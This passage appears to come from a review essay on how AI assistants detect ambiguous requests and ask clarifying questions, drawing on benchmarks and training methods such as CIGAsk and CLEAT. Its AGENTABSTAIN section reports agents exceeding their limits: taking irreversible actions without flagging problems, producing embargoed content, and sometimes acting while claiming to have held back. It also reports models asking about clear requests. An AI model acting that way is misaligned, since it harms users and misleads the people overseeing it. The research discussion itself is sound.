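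A student who challenges the program's judgment that they haven't mastered pronouns may be wrong, so it is reasonable for the program to ask them to prove it with a few exercises. The manager, by contrast, doesn't have to prove that she meant the finance team when she corrects the assistant. But she could be wrong about who is on the finance mailing list, and in that case the assistant should point out the discrepancy instead of accepting her correction without comment.

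Open learner models were also designed to make students think about what they did and didn't know, so time spent on the display could count as studying. This makes it hard to tell whether any improvement comes from a more accurate model or from the extra reflection. Editable assumptions usually don't have this second purpose, so a good classroom result is weak evidence that they would help in an office assistant. A manager gains nothing from reading the assistant's assumptions unless the report she asked for turns out better.

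### Correcting the reasons

An email filter can learn how to sort messages from the ones a user has moved into the right folders. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tried letting users correct the learned pattern directly. In *explanatory debugging*, the program shows the reasons for each decision and the user edits those reasons. They also wanted every edit to have a visible effect and be easy to undo.

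The EluciDebug prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It showed which words had counted towards each folder, and how many messages each folder already held, because the program was more likely to choose a fuller folder. A separate chart showed a bar for each sport next to every word the program used. Users could add words, delete them, or drag a bar up or down.

The bars worked because the underlying method, called naive Bayes, is simple. It multiplies each folder's share of the messages by the probability of each word in that folder, then picks the folder with the higher result. The probability of a word is:

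> (p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

F is the number of times the word has appeared in the folder, and p is a starting value, normally 1, which the user can change by dragging a bar. Suppose the program uses ten words, which together appear 90 times in each folder. "Ice" has appeared three times in hockey messages and once in baseball messages, so its probabilities are 4/100 and 2/100, and it favours hockey by two to one. If the user raises p for hockey from 1 to 5, the hockey probability becomes 8/104 and "ice" favours hockey by nearly four to one. EluciDebug recalculated p as more messages came in, so that the correction wouldn't fade. Dragging a bar in EluciDebug was much closer to giving an order than dragging on the SciNet radar was.

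The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Each started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Of these participants, 37 could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see and edit the program's reasons. On average, this second group added about 34 words and deleted seven of the ten the program started with.

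Accuracy here is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when messages are missed or wrongly included. People who could edit the reasons reached 0.85, compared with 0.77 for people who could only label messages. Those who could edit had labelled 47 messages each, against 182 for the others, and each of their actions improved the score about twice as much.

When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the order reversed, with the people who had only labelled scoring 0.94 and the editors 0.87. Labelling a hockey message is quick, and with enough labels the program could select its words without help. Editing helped more per action, so it suits cases where examples are scarce. The manager's assistant gets only four quarterly reports a year, so she would probably stop using it before it learned from examples that she never wants the figures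 changed.

The editors also seemed to understand the program better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it made decisions, compared with 10.4 for the others. But they could see a chart of important words during the test, and most of the gap came from questions about less obvious words, whose answers were on the chart. They averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size. EluciDebug had explained that effect for every message, but there was no bar to drag for it, and people may have skipped the explanation because they couldn't act on it.

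### What changes with a language model

The designers of these systems knew in advance what kinds of thing a user might have to correct. The train services needed six details about a journey, and EluciDebug had two folders. SciNet's vocabulary was far larger, but everything on the radar was still a keyword from its index. Nobody could list these kinds of thing in advance for "Clean up the quarterly report and send it to the team." The assistant has to choose which of its assumptions to display, and if it leaves out the one about the figures, the manager could catch every mistake on the screen and still send out a report with the wrong total.

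The effect of a correction is also less certain. A bar in EluciDebug represented a number in the formula, so moving it always changed the calculation. When the manager changes "light corrections" to "rewrite", the language model receives that change as text alongside her original request and the report. It will usually follow the change, but the display doesn't guarantee this, so designers have to test whether it does.

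Language models remove one limitation of the older displays, which could accept only the corrections their designers had planned for. A news reader can now ask not to see stories they have already read. Instead of choosing "light corrections" or "rewrite", the manager can type "rewrite the summary but leave the tables alone".

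## What do today's assistants do when a request is unclear?

A user can correct a language model in their own words, but only if they know what it has assumed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance asking their models to check with users when a request is unclear. But when researchers tested a range of models, most usually went ahead without mentioning that anything was missing from the request.

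### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The latest edition, published on 29 October 2026, centres on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

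In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new edition with the previous one. He says OpenAI wants a model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and to cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. The model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. For the manager, the model could supply both a light edit and a rewrite, but this approach wouldn't work when the choice is between emailing the finance team and emailing the whole mailing list.

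OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

The guidance on context, by contrast, can lead an assistant to leave its assumptions unstated. A new subsection, titled "consider context carefully" according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model shouldn't overgeneralise from this material or let it override the details of a request, but should use it silently or naturally when possible. So if the manager used "the team" to mean finance last quarter, the assistant might assume the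 same again without saying so. That spares the manager a tedious explanation when the guess is right, but it also makes a wrong guess harder to notice.

Earlier editions of OpenAI's Model Spec were more direct about assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and a model can drop one if the context suggests the user wouldn't want it. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To prevent this, the model was supposed to identify which actions depended on assumptions about the user's intent and ask about those as appropriate. This resembles the reasoning in Horvitz's calculation, but without numbers.

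Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue than with rules of action, but the two companies want much the same thing when a request is unclear. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, meet standards that the user didn't mention, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply wastes time, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. It wants Claude to be most cautious just before a destructive action.

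Both companies let the model judge when to ask a question, and training doesn't guarantee that it will judge well. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

### Features that build in a check

Some products have built-in ways to check what the user wants, so the decision to check isn't left entirely to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads the project and writes a plan, but changes no files until the user approves. It can also ask multiple-choice questions and let the user type a different answer. When OpenAI launched its deep research tool in 2025, the tool asked a few questions before spending several minutes searching the web and writing a report. Google's version in Gemini first drafted a research plan that the user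 could edit.

These features let users catch a mistake while it is still easy to fix. A programmer who sees "delete the old tables" in a plan can object before the agent deletes anything. But a plan lists what the agent intends to do and may leave out the assumptions behind it. If the manager's assistant planned to "correct errors in the report", she might approve without realising that this included the figures. The model also has to write the questions, so it still needs to spot what is unclear. Most of the research below tests that ability in the model alone, outside a product.

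### Spotting ambiguity without asking about it

Factual questions make for a simple test, because many have more than one right answer. The answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, took 1,000 questions from an existing collection, 575 of them ambiguous, and put them to ten models in two ways. First they asked each model to answer the question. Separately, they asked it to judge whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the models:

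| Model | Judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous | Judged clear questions to be ambiguous | Asked the user about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

The other four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B) asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

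Most of these models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o labeled 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it also labeled 62% of the clear ones that way. If it had asked for clarification each time it did so, most people with a clear question would have had to answer an unnecessary one first. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished the two kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

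The very low rates of asking also owe something to the instructions, because Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly. And the models are several generations old. (The paper describes the two Claude models as version 3.5, though one of its tables lists version 4.5.)

When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models that had asked for clarification most often did so even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also judged fewer of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, 62% instead of 80%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, without checking whether it had several. An assistant that opens the manager's folder and finds a plausible "quarterly report" could make the same mistake and never look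 for the second draft.

The models were also better at some kinds of ambiguity than others. When they correctly called a question ambiguous, they were more likely than people to say that two things shared a name, and much less likely to say that the scope was unclear. The scope is unclear in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle, and in requests like "clean up the report."

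People don't always ask either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared language models with people who were giving and following instructions in a building task. When an instruction such as "that but on the other side" could refer to more than one thing, the people rarely asked and mostly acted on a guess, while the models sometimes asked. Some of the ambiguities that people let pass caused confusion they had to sort out later. Guessing can be reasonable when two people talk throughout a task, because they notice a wrong guess quickly, but an agent that works alone for an hour doesn't get that early correction.

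### Coding agents that could have asked

Asking a question is only useful if the agent can use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested this with software bugs. GPT-4o wrote vaguer versions of 500 real problem reports from a standard coding benchmark, with fewer code snippets and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the bug from the full report, from the vague report alone, or from the vague report after questioning a simulated user who had the full one. In the last case, the instructions required them to ask questions.

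All six models fixed significantly more bugs when they asked clarifying questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full bug reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes did well without asking, apparently because it already had the missing details, perhaps from seeing these public bug reports in training.

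In a second experiment, the agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each received either a full or a vague report, so the best agent would ask only about the vague ones. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked. The team therefore tried a neutral instruction, that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one, that asking was critical to success. They counted questions only in the first three turns, because agents that didn't ask early rarely recovered.

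| Model | Neutral: asked about vague reports | Neutral: asked about full reports | Strong: asked about vague reports | Strong: asked about full reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

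Only Claude Sonnet 4 responded to the strong instruction as a developer would hope, by asking more often about vague reports and less often about full ones. Llama asked about nearly everything. DeepSeek-v2 asked much less than before, which is hard to explain, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. So developers can't predict how adding "ask if you're unsure" to an agent's instructions will affect it without testing the model they use.

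The models also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 looked through the code first, then asked an average of four questions about things it couldn't learn from the code. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got only slightly more information. When Qwen asked which files to change, it often searched for them again anyway, and it fixed slightly fewer bugs in those cases. DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug might not know. Like Claude, the manager's assistant could open both drafts to see which one is current, then ask only whether "the team" means finance.

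The experiment probably overstates how much asking helps an agent in ordinary work, because the simulated user answered every question it could, which real users may not do, and the vague reports left out more than people usually leave out. Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps when it asked (about 75) than when it didn't (about 65).

### Research agents that answer a different question

A wrong assumption is harder to see in a research report than in a bug fix, which passes or fails its tests. A report can be well written and well sourced and still not be what the user wanted. Wen and colleagues studied this problem with *deep research agents*, which run a series of searches and write a long report with citations.

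They based their tests on the researchers' logs described earlier, where comparing 176 pairs of first and final queries revealed what people had left out. The first query lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of the pairs. It lacked a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison, in 33%. Some queries lacked more than one of these, so the percentages total more than 100%.

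To test agents on the same gaps, the team took detailed questions from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini remove or blur one kind of information at a time, or all kinds at once. Two team members checked the results and revised some that sounded unnatural or kept too much detail. The team had also tried the method on the researchers' final queries. GPT-4o correctly told those rewrites apart from the researchers' real first attempts 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, so the rewrites were fairly realistic.

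Three agents then answered the original and rewritten questions. DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi DeepResearch are small models that their developers trained for this work, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against what the complete question had asked for. On ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, scores out of 1 fell by more than half when the rewrite removed everything it could:

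| Agent | Score with complete question | Score with stripped question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 13% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1% | 6% | 93% |

On the other two benchmarks, scores for stripped questions fell by between 26% and 53%. Removing only the scope or a technical term usually caused a smaller but still clear drop, while removing only preferences often made no significant difference.

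Part of this drop was unavoidable. One question asked how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, and the rewrite replaced the name with "a fungus". An agent could not find out by searching which fungus the user meant, so it could only guess or ask. DR Tulu wrote about a different group of fungi that trap worms and about the fruiting bodies of mushrooms. Another question, about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, lost its mention of tonsils, and DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood. Some missing details did not matter. When the rewrite of a question about a skin disease left out that it was moderate to severe, DR Tulu's answer covered those cases anyway and still got full marks.

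Wen and colleagues checked whether the cited documents supported the claims in the reports, and found no significant change when the questions became vaguer. For GPT-5.4, 71% of the cited documents supported the claims with complete questions and 69% with vaguer ones. For DR Tulu, about half did in both cases. The researchers could check this only for these two agents, on two of the benchmarks. Checking a report's references may therefore not reveal that it answers a different question from the one the user meant.

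The agents' searches suggest how this happened. With stripped questions, fewer of the words in their search queries came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor any document the agent had found. Wen and colleagues attribute the latter to what the model learned in training. The agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

In the table, "did neither" is the group Wen and colleagues call Unaware, meaning that the agent answered without any sign in its reasoning or its report that something was missing. This was the most common response for every agent overall, but on DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51% of the stripped questions. The agents rarely asked for clarification, except for GPT-5.4, which did so for 13% to 18% of stripped questions but for fewer than 2% of those that lacked only their scope. The agents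 were least likely to ask about missing scope, even though it was the most common gap in the researchers' own queries.

Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. The requests were made unclear in one of four ways, by removing scope, blurring terms, removing preferences, or doing all three. In three of these four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice the gap. At first sight, this counts against showing users what an assistant assumes.

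But no user was present to correct a wrong assumption, so the catch rate was zero. The questions being compared also differed. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent may overlook a gap when the intended meaning is easy to guess, and state an assumption when the meaning is less certain. "A mineral adsorbent" in a question about biogas might cause little trouble, while "a fungus" leaves an agent with thousands of species to choose from. If so, the agents stated assumptions on the harder questions, where they would have lost more quality anyway. To test whether stating assumptions helps, agents would have to answer the same questions with and without stating them, and users would have to be able to respond.

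The study also leaves out commercial deep research products, because their developers don't reveal the search steps that the team wanted to analyse. A product that always starts by asking questions or showing an editable plan might do much better, even if it uses the same model.

### Agents that should have stopped

An assistant that misreads a request for a report wastes the user's time, but an agent that can send email or move money may do something the user can't undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. Language models generated 263 pairs of tasks and simulated workplaces with tools for jobs such as sending email and deleting files. In one version of each task, the agent had everything it needed. In the other, a single change made it wrong to go ahead, for example because the request left out a necessary detail or two sources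 contradicted each other. The agent passed the second version if it refused or asked for clarification. It had to pass both versions to get credit for the pair, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero.

The test covered 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several developers of open-weight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with credit for 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53.4%, GPT-5.5 52.5%, and GPT-4o was last with 33.0%. Most of the 17 are more recent than the models in the tests of factual questions and bug reports, though newer models have since replaced several of them. On average, models passed 81% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59% of those they shouldn't have.

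On average, the 17 models did worse on requests that allowed more than one action (about 39% of pairs) than on requests with a missing detail (about 51%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33% on ambiguous actions and 69% on missing details. This may be because a missing detail can be obvious. An agent can't book a flight without a date, but it can email "the team" as soon as it finds any list with that name.

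The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. Liu and colleagues found that when the agent should have held back, it did so in 62% of tasks that only asked for information and 59% of tasks that involved an action such as sending or deleting. By the earlier calculation, the models should have been much more cautious with actions that can't be undone, such as sending the manager's report.

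In 20% of the runs in which agents should have held back, they went ahead without mentioning a problem. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't explain that they had stopped, so the user wouldn't know what was needed. The rarest failure, at under 3%, was to act and then claim to have held back. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before pointing out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other, which left the passenger without a flight.

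In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had received the relevant information from one of its tools. In one case, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content anyway. These failures look like a more serious version of what Su and Cardie found with factual questions.

Under the benchmark's scoring, an agent failed if it announced its assumption and then took the action, even if the user could easily have reversed it. That standard is right for an irreversible action like sending the email, but it is too strict for a light edit to a copy of the report, where going ahead and telling the manager would be sensible. The scores are therefore a better guide to how agents handle the email than to how they handle the edit.

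Newer models were not always better at recognising tasks they should leave alone. Claude models improved at this by 13 percentage points between generations and Gemini models by 22, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it while getting better at completing tasks. Across all the models, an agent that could complete a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop when the same task had something wrong with it.

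## How can a model be trained to ask the right question at the right time?

Adding "ask if you're unsure" to the instructions helps some models but not others, so several research groups have tried training models to ask. The training has to teach a model to decide whether to ask and to choose a question whose answer changes what it does. Suppose the manager writes "send it to the team" and the assistant replies, "Could you give me more detail?" The assistant was right to stop and ask, but a question this vague probably won't get a useful answer. If she had written "send it to the six people in finance", asking "Finance, or the whole mailing list?" would be precise but would waste her time, because she had already said which.

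Most of this work uses *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts the same task several times, a formula gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward based only on the final result gives little indication of which question, if any, improved that result, so researchers have looked for ways to reward the questions themselves.

### Measuring what a question tells the assistant

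*Information gain* is the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If p stands for the probability of each possible intent, then:

> entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that "the team" means finance, 25% that it means the whole mailing list, and 25% that it means the heads of department. The entropy is 1.5 bits. The expected gain from a question is 1.5 bits minus the average entropy that remains after the answer.

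| Question | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Who do you mean by the team?" (she names one group) | 0 | 1.5 bits |
| "Do you mean finance?" | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| "Do you mean the whole mailing list?" | 0.69 | 0.81 bits |
| "Can you tell me more about the team?" (she says "the usual people") | 1.5 | 0 |

A question can reveal something about a user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer would not.

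The table also relies on a short list of possible intents, but nobody can list everything that "clean up the quarterly report" might mean. Training can avoid the need for a list because the researchers already know the correct result for each practice task. They can measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a model assigns to that result.

### CIGAsk

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, September 2026) applies this idea in a training method called CIGAsk. The main tests used questions about financial tables. In one, a simulated user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model without the training asked for more context, the user restated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. A model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered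 correctly.

CIGAsk scores a question in four steps:

1. The model asks its question, and a simulated user who knows the intended meaning replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which the training never changes, calculates the probability of the correct answer given the conversation so far.
3. The frozen copy repeats the calculation with the user's reply deleted and the question left in.
4. The method subtracts the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first.

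> gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. A rise from 0.02 to 0.06 gives the same gain, because the gain depends only on the ratio. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3, so this question adds about 0.33 to the reward before the training procedure rescales it. Both calculations include the question, so the model gets no credit for hinting at the answer in the question's wording.

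This score can't teach a model to start asking, since an attempt without a question has nothing to score. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty at the end of each attempt, using labels in the training data that mark each request as ambiguous or clear:

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The final answer also earns between 0 and 1 for how closely it matches the correct one. Training compares attempts at the same request, so only the difference within each row matters. Asking earns 0.6 more than not asking when the request is ambiguous, and 0.3 less when it is clear. In the main experiments, a second or third question carries no extra penalty.

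To find out what each part does, Li and colleagues removed them in turn from the training of a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Without information gain | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
| Without the bonus | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Without either | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

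The bonus mainly affects when the model asks, and information gain mainly affects how useful its questions are. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Without the bonus, the model also wrote more faulty questions, such as ones where it made up the user's answer.

Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so a model that asks questions on 26% of clear requests would interrupt users needlessly more often than usefully. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. The same training worked better on a Gemma model, which asked a question on 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, or 130 useful interruptions and 26 needless ones per 1,000 requests.

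### Two methods from June 2026

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work alongside a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's actions, the small model decides whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is the increase in the probability of the customer's true goal, whereas CIGAsk uses the probability of the correct answer. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds clutter can score below that.

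Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model four to five times larger asked twice as many questions, and success was slightly lower than with no questions. Rewarding questions that another language model judged good didn't work reliably either. With one agent, success on airline tasks fell from 14% to 8%, even though the judging model had approved the questions.

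The gains were small partly because missing information wasn't the agents' main problem. When Deng and colleagues gave one agent the customer's complete goal at the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18%. The trained questioner raised it to 17.8%.

Deng and colleagues let the model calculate its own rewards during training, which CIGAsk avoids. When Li and colleagues tried this with CIGAsk, the model asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score after asking fell to 0.36. They think the reward drifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues' customer-service model still improved steadily, so self-scoring may be a problem only for some tasks.

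Matsnev's method, the other one from June, uses a prompt and no training. The model gives a separate rating of its uncertainty about the request, from 0 to 1, and asks the user a question if the rating reaches a threshold. Averaged over five models, this improved the F1 score for spotting vague household tasks by 73% compared with a single confidence rating. But the ratings weren't comparable across models. With the threshold at 0.75, DeepSeek asked questions on 98% of the vague household tasks and GPT-5.1 on 4%.

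The extra rating also lowered average success over five sets of tasks from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the models reasoned too much about whether the request was complete and too little about how to do the task. The method also doesn't test whether the agent asks the right question, because the simulated user revealed the entire goal as soon as the agent asked about a vague task.

### CLEAT

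CLEAT, from October 2026, measures whether asking leads to a better result than carrying on without asking. This is the value of information, as in Horvitz's kind of calculation, but measured for the actual assistant, including the mistakes it makes when using the answer.

A language model lists up to six details that might be missing at a given point in a practice conversation. The system then completes the task five times from that point, with the same hidden goal each time. Twice it continues without a question, twice it first asks about a detail that looks promising, and once it first asks about another detail. The value of a question is the average score with it minus the average score without it. If the runs with a question scored 0.9 and 0.7 and the runs without it scored 0.4 and 0.6, its value would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A small network called the controller learns to predict these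 values. When the assistant is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

The value of a question changes during training, so CLEAT keeps measuring it. In one practice task, a user wanted a script to average a column in a data file but didn't say which one. The untrained model always used the first column. After training, the model wrote a script that let the user name the column, so there was less reason to ask. Training can also make an answer more useful. When a traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane", the untrained model copied the phrase into a search that failed, while the trained one booked flights on a single airline.

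Huang and colleagues also tried using information gain to choose which questions the model practised. Success fell from 35% to 23% on airline tasks and from 25% to 21% on telecom tasks, but hardly changed on retail tasks. They suggest that asking informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to complete the tasks.

One of their tests was IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a benchmark that Qian, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tell Me More!* It contains everyday instructions with notes on what is missing and how much each detail matters. In the notes for "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the name of the city is rated essential and the meaning of "best" less important. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and suggested the notes, which people then revised.

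CLEAT asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague IN3 instructions. It judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, up from 65.74% before training. But the test set has 95 vague instructions and only 13 clear ones, so an assistant that always asked would judge correctly in 88% of cases. The two CLEAT figures imply that it asked needlessly about roughly 28% of the clear instructions, though 13 are too few for a reliable estimate. CLEAT also recovered 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance, up from 54% before training. This is better evidence of progress, because asking vague questions out of habit wouldn't have achieved it.

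These papers don't compare CLEAT with CIGAsk. CIGAsk can score a question without finishing the task, but every practice request needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label. CLEAT doesn't need ambiguity labels, but it has to run the task several times to estimate a question's value. CLEAT seems the better fit for the manager's report, whose quality depends on more than one correct answer, if someone can supply a sensible score for the finished report.

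### Which questions help a coding agent

*Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), first studied what makes a question useful and then rewarded those qualities, because running a coding task to the end for every possible question would take too much computing. The researchers removed different kinds of information from 500 real bug reports and gave a coding agent 700 of the resulting versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the incomplete ones.

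They estimated the contribution of each kind of information with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one item over different combinations of the others. They used the results to train CLARITI, a model that asks questions before the coding agent starts work. The table compares the estimated importance of each kind of information with the share of questions that GPT-5 and CLARITI asked about it.

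| Information | Share of importance | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 34% | 10% | 26% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% | 16% | 12% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| How to reproduce the bug | 14% | 30% | 20% |
| What should happen instead | 11% | 22% | 17% |
| Outside references | 7% | 2% | 6% |

The estimates are uncertain enough that the true order could be different. Still, it makes sense that error messages come first, since they often show which part of the code failed.

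A question about something important is no use if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. By that measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. These tended to be about information the user could get, such as an error message, the Python version or the output of a command. A user reporting a bug may never have seen the inside of the program, so they may not be able to answer "What is the middleware execution order?" Similarly, the manager can say who should get her report, but she may not know which permissions the mailing list uses.

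As the agent asked more questions, its success rate levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. Deng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the limit on questions. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or declined. Both teams suspect that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent.

CLARITI's reward gave equal weight to four qualities: asking for something new, avoiding stock questions, being answerable, and asking about an important kind of information. On 250 shortened bug reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, and 36.8% with CLARITI's. The last two results differ by three bugs, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. With the full reports, the agent fixed 41.6%.

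When the team left answerability out of the reward, success dropped to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm, but the evidence is mixed. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop. Before reinforcement learning, 38% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, slightly more than in the finished version, yet the agent fixed only 24.2% of the bugs with its help.

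### Goals that questions don't uncover

A user may answer every question and still leave out something important. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay their rent. They expect it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from their current account and overdraws it. They didn't mention the card because they assumed the chatbot already knew.

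In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan published a test of this problem using planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing planetary rovers. Each model saw some of a person's goals and the plan the person expected it to follow, and had to work out the remaining goals. In one experiment the models answered immediately, and in another they first questioned a simulated user who knew every goal.

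Even after asking questions, the models found only 37% to 70% of the hidden goals, depending on the model and the type of puzzle. Asking raised Gemma's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. Qwen also invented extra goals in 36% of its answers after asking, up from 11%.

Part of the problem was the simulated user, which sometimes gave false information, such as telling the model that its list of goals was already complete. At other times it listed all the goals, which should have made the puzzle easy. The models had not been specifically trained to ask questions, so a trained one might do better. But the results show that an assistant can ask a reasonable question, get a reply and end up further from what the user wants. If the manager's assistant asks about the figures and she says "just make sure they're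 right", it might take that as permission to change them.

### The trouble with simulated users

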